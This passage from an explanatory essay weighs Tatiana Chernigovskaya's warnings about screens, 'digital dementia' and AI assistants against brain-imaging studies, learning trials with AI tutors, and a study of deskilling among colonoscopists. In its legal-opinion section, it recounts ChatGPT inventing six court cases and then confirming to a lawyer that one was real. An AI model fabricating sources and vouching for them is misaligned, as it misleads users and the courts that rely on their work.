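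Both teams also scanned everyone only once, so the scans can't show whether the brain differences came before or after the gaming. People with weaker self-control may have slightly different brains and be more likely to get addicted. Sleep loss, depression or drinking might affect both the brain and the time a person spends online. Even the finding about longer addiction doesn't prove that addiction changed the brain, because the people with the weakest self-control may have got addicted earliest.

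Research on gaming and attention faced this problem years ago. Barros recounts that Green and Bavelier found gamers better than non-gamers at ignoring distracting information, which looked like a benefit of gaming. After Boot and colleagues repeated the comparison with more tasks, it was no longer clear whether games improve attention or attract people who already have good attention. For the same reason, a single comparison can't prove that games harm the brain.

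Barros also mentions a brain-scan study that points the other way. Researchers scanned young adults before and after six days of searching the internet for an hour a day. White matter in several tracts looked more orderly afterwards, and the improvement was greater than in a comparison group that did no searching, but connections between some regions involved in long-term memory became weaker. Brains change with practice of almost any kind, as scans of jugglers, pianists and taxi drivers have shown, so "physical changes" are not in themselves damage, nor does this study show that internet searching heals white matter. Chernigovskaya also relies on the brain's ability to change with practice when she recommends difficult books.

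Later research on internet addiction has looked more at brain activity than at structure. *Study Reveals Internet Addiction in Teens Affects 4 Key Brain Networks* (2024) describes a University College London review of studies covering 237 adolescents. In those with internet addiction, the network that supports decision-making was less active. This finding is again about addiction, and lower activity does not necessarily mean that tissue has been lost. Marina Eberhard, a neuropsychologist, expects children with gadgets to grow up anxious and distractible, but she said in Channel One's *Дети и гаджеты* (2026) ("Children and gadgets") that "for now" specialists cannot assert that the brain itself will physically change.

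### Scanning the same children twice

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by scanning the same children repeatedly. The largest project of this kind is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which recruited almost 12,000 American children aged nine and ten. In *Impact of digital screen media activity on functional brain organization in late childhood*, Jack Miller and colleagues (2023) used the study's data to examine how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They found no sign that children who used screens more had a less healthy pattern, and no significant effect of screen use on how the children's brains matured over two years.

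In *Long-term impact of digital media on brain development in children*, Nivins and colleagues (2024) followed children from the same project for four years, this time measuring the size of brain structures. Social media, video games and television made no difference to the development of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, or of the striatum, which is involved in reward and habit. The cerebellum grew differently in children who used social media heavily, but only by 0.03 standard deviations over the four years, which the researchers considered negligible. They called for a longer follow-up, noting that the trend seemed to be speeding up towards the end.

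These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary screen use visibly wears the brain away. They are weaker evidence about very young children, because nobody scanned these participants before they were nine. A smaller study that Barros cites found less orderly white matter in the language tracts of preschoolers who used screens a lot. But it scanned each child only once, and parents who allow less screen time may also read to their children more. The large project also relied on children's own reports of their screen time, which are often wrong.

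### How "digital dementia" reached Russia

Dementia is a loss of mental abilities severe enough to interfere with everyday life, usually because a disease is destroying nerve cells. The term "digital dementia" came from South Korea. According to the German psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer, doctors there noticed in the 2000s that more and more young adults had trouble with memory and concentration, and that their emotions had become shallower. Spitzer made the term famous with his 2012 book *Digitale Demenz*, which came out in Russian as *Антимозг* ("Anti-brain").

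Spitzer compares the brain to a muscle that grows with use and withers without it. He also compares dementia to a descent that takes longer the higher a person starts, an argument Gavrilova (2022) repeats almost in full in *Развитие цифровой деменции* ("The development of digital dementia"). Someone who sets out from a sand dune is soon at sea level, while someone coming down from Everest stays high up for a long time. On this account, phones can do harm without killing any nerve cells, because a child who lets a computer do the thinking develops less mental ability and so, decades later, starts the descent from a lower point and reaches the bottom sooner.

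The idea that education and mental activity give people a reserve against dementia is respectable, but Spitzer has to show that children who use devices build less of that reserve. His best example is navigation. Maksimenko cites a finding that people following GPS directions have less activity in the hippocampus than people finding their own way, and Barros cites another that links heavier GPS use to a decline in spatial memory. These findings are decent support for the view that people get worse at finding their way if they stop doing it, but they don't show that memory for poems or faces gets worse too.

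Russian writers have used the term "digital dementia" less carefully than they have made the argument behind it. Nechunaev, the Novosibirsk lecturer who wrote about overcoming clip thinking, repeats Spitzer's account that Korean doctors had identified a new disease. He adds a Russian coinage, "informational pseudo-debility", for people who become addicted to information and stop wanting to think. He admits that the definition is vague enough to fit anybody, including himself. He had got into the habit of playing recorded lectures while he cooked or fell asleep, even though he taught his students to listen attentively and take notes.

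Gavrilova, a schoolteacher in Orenburg, calls digital dementia the real disease of the twenty-first century, though she says it has no official recognition. The symptoms she lists include delayed development, anxiety and fits of causeless anger, all of which can have many other causes. She reports that pupils with an average mark of 3, a bare pass in Russia, spend over 55% of their free time on devices, against 40% for those with 4s and 5s. But doing badly at school may itself lead pupils to spend more time on their phones. The term has since appeared in a leading Russian neurology journal, where Shavlovskaya's *The problem of digital overload* (2025) cites several papers on it. Barros, who reviewed the wider literature, says the term still lacks robust evidence.

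### Older people who use technology

If digital devices caused anything like dementia, older people who use them would probably decline faster. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin tested this in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (2025), which pooled 57 studies of more than 411,000 adults with an average age of about 69. The odds of cognitive impairment were 58% lower among those who used digital technology. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was about 26% lower at any given point. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for education, income and health.

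These numbers do not show that a smartphone protects the brain. Someone whose memory is beginning to fail may give up the computer because it has become confusing, and Alzheimer's disease can develop for a decade or more before diagnosis, so even in a study lasting several years, an early symptom may look like a cause. People who take up new technology late in life may also be more curious or have more friends to write to, and statistical adjustment can only partly account for these differences. Many of the studies recorded only whether people used a computer or the internet, so emailing grandchildren and scrolling through short videos all evening would both count as use.

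Benge and Scullin's participants also grew up with books and paper maps. In Spitzer's terms, they had built their mountains before the first smartphone appeared, so even a perfect study of them could not show how smartphones affect children who have had one from the start. Laurie Manwell and colleagues (2022) nevertheless predicted in *Digital dementia in the internet generation* that excessive screen time in childhood will greatly increase the number of people with Alzheimer's disease later this century. Testing this prediction will take decades, since a child born in 2007, the year of the first iPhone, will not turn 65 until 2072.

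## AI assistants and the fear of machine-like people

Chernigovskaya worries more about AI assistants than about phones that store numbers, because an assistant can also do some of the user's thinking. In the March 2025 interview with St Petersburg University, she said that if she lost the ability to think because she had delegated it to AI, it would be her own fault. She called companies short-sighted for using AI to get faster results from their employees, and asked whether they had considered what would happen in five years.

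Chernigovskaya based her warning about lost creativity on unnamed journal articles. They cannot have included the best-known experiment on the subject, an MIT study of essay writers, because it came out three months later. She may have been thinking of a survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which the Russian-language press covered that February, but it asked about critical thinking rather than creativity.

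### Who checks the legal opinion

In her August 2026 lecture, Chernigovskaya said that AI can already draft legal opinions but may cite sources that do not exist, so people have to spend time and money checking its work. In 2023, a New York judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was.

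Judging whether a case supports an argument takes a lawyer, even though anyone with access to a legal database can confirm that the case exists. Lawyers learn to make that judgment partly by drafting opinions themselves. If trainees leave the drafting to AI, a firm may eventually have no one who can check the AI's work. НИА Нижний Новгород does not report that Chernigovskaya took the argument this far, but this reasoning would explain why she thinks the harm might take years to appear.

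In 2025 she told a more flattering story about AI. The rector of a Moscow university had asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek who she was, and within minutes it produced a detailed account of her teachers, her early work and how her interests had changed. She was shocked and said she would find it hard to write anything like it about a colleague. She could judge the account because she knew her own career, but a student would have had to trust it.

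### Understanding as compression

"Understanding is compression," Chernigovskaya said in the same lecture, meaning that a person who understands a long text can say what it is about. The agency reports that she cited the philosopher David Chalmers on the difference between thinking and understanding, but it is unclear whether she also credited him with the idea of compression. That idea is more closely associated with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who argued in *The Limits of Reason* (2006) that a theory explains data only if it is shorter than the data. For example, a one-line law can fit a thousand measurements of falling stones and also predict how the next stone will fall.

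AI assistants summarise long texts in seconds, which is a problem for her definition, because either they understand to some degree or understanding takes more than compression. The definition is still useful for students, since someone who reads a ready-made summary gets the result without having to decide what matters. In the 2024 interview with RIA Novosti, she joked about people who put on headphones and learn from *Anna Karenina* that cheating on your husband is bad because you can get hit by a locomotive. A listener who hasn't read the novel can't tell what such a summary left out.

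Leonid Ashkinazi, a physics teacher and magazine editor, wants a definition of understanding that researchers can test. In *Искусственный – это естественно, или Против артифобии* ("The artificial is natural, or against artiphobia"), he proposes that understanding a text means working out which sense of an ambiguous word it uses and connecting new information with what one already knows. He says AI can understand by this standard. Chernigovskaya also studies ambiguity, but neither of them mentions the other.

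### Implants, fast decisions and passive people

The fear that people are becoming like machines appears most clearly in the two talks that Excellence Reporter transcribed. In one, Chernigovskaya lists body parts that surgeons can replace, from knees and hips to hearts and lungs, and says a chip in the brain can already improve intelligence and memory. She asks at what point we stop being human, but doesn't answer.

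She was exaggerating about the chip. Brain implants calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and the closest thing to a memory chip was an experiment on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* that stimulating the hippocampus improved the patients' scores on memory tests by about a third. The technique may one day help people with failing memories, but the study did not show that it makes healthy people cleverer.

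Her question resembles the old puzzle about how many grains of sand a person can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. Nobody can name the number, but a heap is still different from a single grain. Ashkinazi raises the same question about brain chips and suggests speaking of a "degree of artificiality" instead of looking for a border. Chernigovskaya doesn't seem to think artificial parts make anyone less human. In 2024 she thanked technologists for replacement hearts and joints, and called Stephen Hawking, who lectured through a speech synthesiser, the best brain on the planet. A brain chip may trouble her more than a new knee because it acts on thought directly. But in the undated interview that Figovsky supplied, she also says that everything people think and feel depends on the body, so the chip and the knee can differ only in degree.

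She also says in the talk that powerful systems now decide in nanoseconds whether to start a war. This can't be literally true, because light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, but an air-defence system with a few seconds to react would raise the same problem. This is a fear of losing control over machines rather than of becoming like them. She returned to it in 2025, saying that people must remain "the master in the house" and that they would not be able to shut AI down.

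Chernigovskaya has pleaded that people are more than machines for consuming hamburgers. The machine here is a person who takes in whatever arrives and has stopped using their own judgement, which can happen without an implant. This is the version of the fear that she clearly holds, and she returned to it in 2025 when she spoke about AI.

Maxim Krongauz, a linguist at two Moscow universities, warns that people adapt to whomever they talk to most, so those who mainly talk to AI may become "more direct, stricter and clearer" and lose subtext and irony, РИА Новости reported in September 2026. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that speakers in academic YouTube talks used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. This is some evidence that AI affects vocabulary, but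 it doesn't show that people are losing irony. Chernigovskaya does not make Krongauz's argument in the interviews, the talks or the reports of her lecture. Her complaints about language concern text-message shorthand such as "plz", and as a remedy she would have students write half a page in the style of Lermontov.

### What happens when people write with ChatGPT

The MIT study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. They divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another could use a search engine, and the third had no help. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each, while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity. Signals from different brain regions were most closely coordinated in people who wrote unaided and least coordinated in those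 who used ChatGPT.

After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two in each of the other groups. Auzan's students also couldn't remember their own slides, but there was no comparison group in their case. The most likely explanation is that people do not commit sentences to memory when they have not composed them. The result is weak evidence about their memory for anything else.

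Kosmyna's team also looked for effects that lasted after people stopped using ChatGPT. In a fourth session, those who had been using it wrote without help, and their brain signals were less coordinated than those of people who had written unaided from the start. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in this session, nine from each of these two groups. Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone (2025) pointed out in The Conversation that the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time, while the others had already done so three times. The difference may therefore reflect familiarity with the task. In a published comment on the study, Miloš Stanković and colleagues (2026) criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

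None of this amounts to brain damage, as Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work and in education, argues in *Against "Brain Damage"*. A brain with less to do is less active, just as legs work less in a lift than on the stairs. As with memory, only a much longer study could show lasting harm.

For the Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft survey *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used it there at least once a week. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. According to Zerkalo (2025), about 36% said they had deliberately thought critically to avoid errors by the AI. One had checked ChatGPT's answers twice for fear of making a mistake in a professional assessment.

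Lee's team relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought and did not examine their brains, although Zerkalo's headline warned of dangerous side effects for the brain. People who trust AI may use it for easier tasks, which need less checking, or they may never have checked things carefully. The survey is good evidence that people often feel they think less when they use AI, which is unsurprising if they used it to save effort.

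Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing Chernigovskaya's claim about creativity in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. Across two experiments, 1,100 participants did tasks such as inventing new uses for an everyday object, some of them with AI help, and then everyone worked alone. The help improved results while it lasted. Afterwards, those who had received it did no better than the others, and in some tests they did worse. The unaided test came straight after the help, so people may simply have been stuck on the AI's suggestions, but the result fits her fear.

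### The same chatbot as answer key and as tutor

Vladislav Lektorsky, the philosopher who chairs the Academy of Sciences council on AI to which Chernigovskaya belongs, worries mainly about schoolchildren. In www1.ru's *Schoolchild asked AI* (2026), he says that pupils turn to ChatGPT for all kinds of answers and stop thinking, and that a pupil used to trusting it would believe even that 2 × 2 = 5. Most pupils would notice that mistake, so a plausible error in a topic they are still learning is more dangerous. Lektorsky wants schools to decide where AI is useful and where it is unacceptable.

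Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, which gave answers on request. Others had a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4, that was given the correct solutions and teachers' hints and instructed to guide pupils without giving the answer away. A comparison group had only books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

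| Pupils practised with | Result in practice, against the comparison group | Result in the exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded tutor | 127% better | No significant difference |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, which was right only about half the time. They did not realise that they had learned less. The guarded tutor avoided this harm, but it did not raise exam results, even though pupils using it did far better on the practice exercises. A teacher who looked only at the exercises would have thought both tools very successful.

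Chernigovskaya's remedy for AI-written student papers, an oral defence with searching questions, fits these results well. In 2024 she discussed a proposal to accept papers if GPT had written no more than 40% of them. She objected that nobody can measure the share, and that a student accused of exceeding the limit could sue. She wanted AI-written papers banned altogether, and asked whether anyone would like to be treated by a doctor who had AI write their student papers. But nobody can prove who wrote a paper, so she recommends the oral defence. Like the Turkish exam, it tests what students can do without the tool, and it works however they produced the text.

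Later trials of AI tutors have found a gain, almost no effect and a loss. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most. Google was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the teaching site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their small gains were similar to those from Khan Academy alone.

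Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 30 instructors at a US university, published as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. Sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course. A randomly chosen student with access would therefore do better than one without it only about 40% of the time. So a program called a tutor does not necessarily teach well, and adults can lose out as well as children.

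These results differ partly because the students used the AI differently. Laura Bojarskaitė, a neuroscientist interviewed for RCL's *How Is AI Changing Our Brains?*, compares AI to a crutch when it replaces a person's thinking and to a training tool when it encourages people to explain, check and argue. In Sierra Leone, a teacher could see that pupils worked on the problems themselves. In Tennessee, the tutor could have little effect on pupils who did not open it. The university result is harder to explain, but students who can get help at any hour may well ask for it before they have tried. The results also depend on what the AI replaces, since a pupil with few books and a crowded classroom has more to gain from a tutor than a student who could have gone to the instructor.

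### Doctors who had got used to help

All these trials concern people who are still learning. The best evidence that experienced people can get out of practice in making judgements comes from medicine, where AI is used in a way very close to the one Chernigovskaya welcomes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the program, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

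The researchers did not assign doctors to the program at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed in the meantime. Still, these were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months. In 2025 Chernigovskaya said that brilliant doctors have a "clinical acumen" that comes from experience, not textbooks. She did not connect this with her praise for AI that reads X-rays, but if doctors gain acumen by looking at patients and images, they may lose some of it when a program does this for them. Patients could still be better off if the program finds more than the doctors miss when working without it.

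### Freed for harder work

The usual reply to Chernigovskaya is that people who delegate routine work have more time for difficult work. Yury Chekhovich is similarly hopeful in his Izvestia column *Общество готовых ответов* (2026) ("The society of ready-made answers"), where he discusses turning AI into an amplifier of human intellect. Research on pocket calculators gives this view some support. Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effects of calculators on students' achievement and attitude levels in precollege mathematics classes* and found that calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils took the tests without them.

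A calculator, however, leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can take over the whole problem. Ashkinazi does not address this difference. His essay is mostly about people's fear of AI, and it answers several of Chernigovskaya's claims about AI's limits. On lost practice he offers only a joke, that people will still be capable of learning to multiply two by three without a calculator when they finally have to.

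AI has also taken over much of the harder work. In August 2026 Chernigovskaya said, according to НИА Нижний Новгород, that AI behaves as if it had a real picture of the world but has none, and that it has trouble transferring knowledge between fields. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

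RIA Novosti reported that Chernigovskaya had asked at an Academy of Sciences conference what people would do if AI began making discoveries like Newton's. One answer is that they can keep doing difficult things even if machines do them better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play. They train with chess programs but have to play without them in tournaments.
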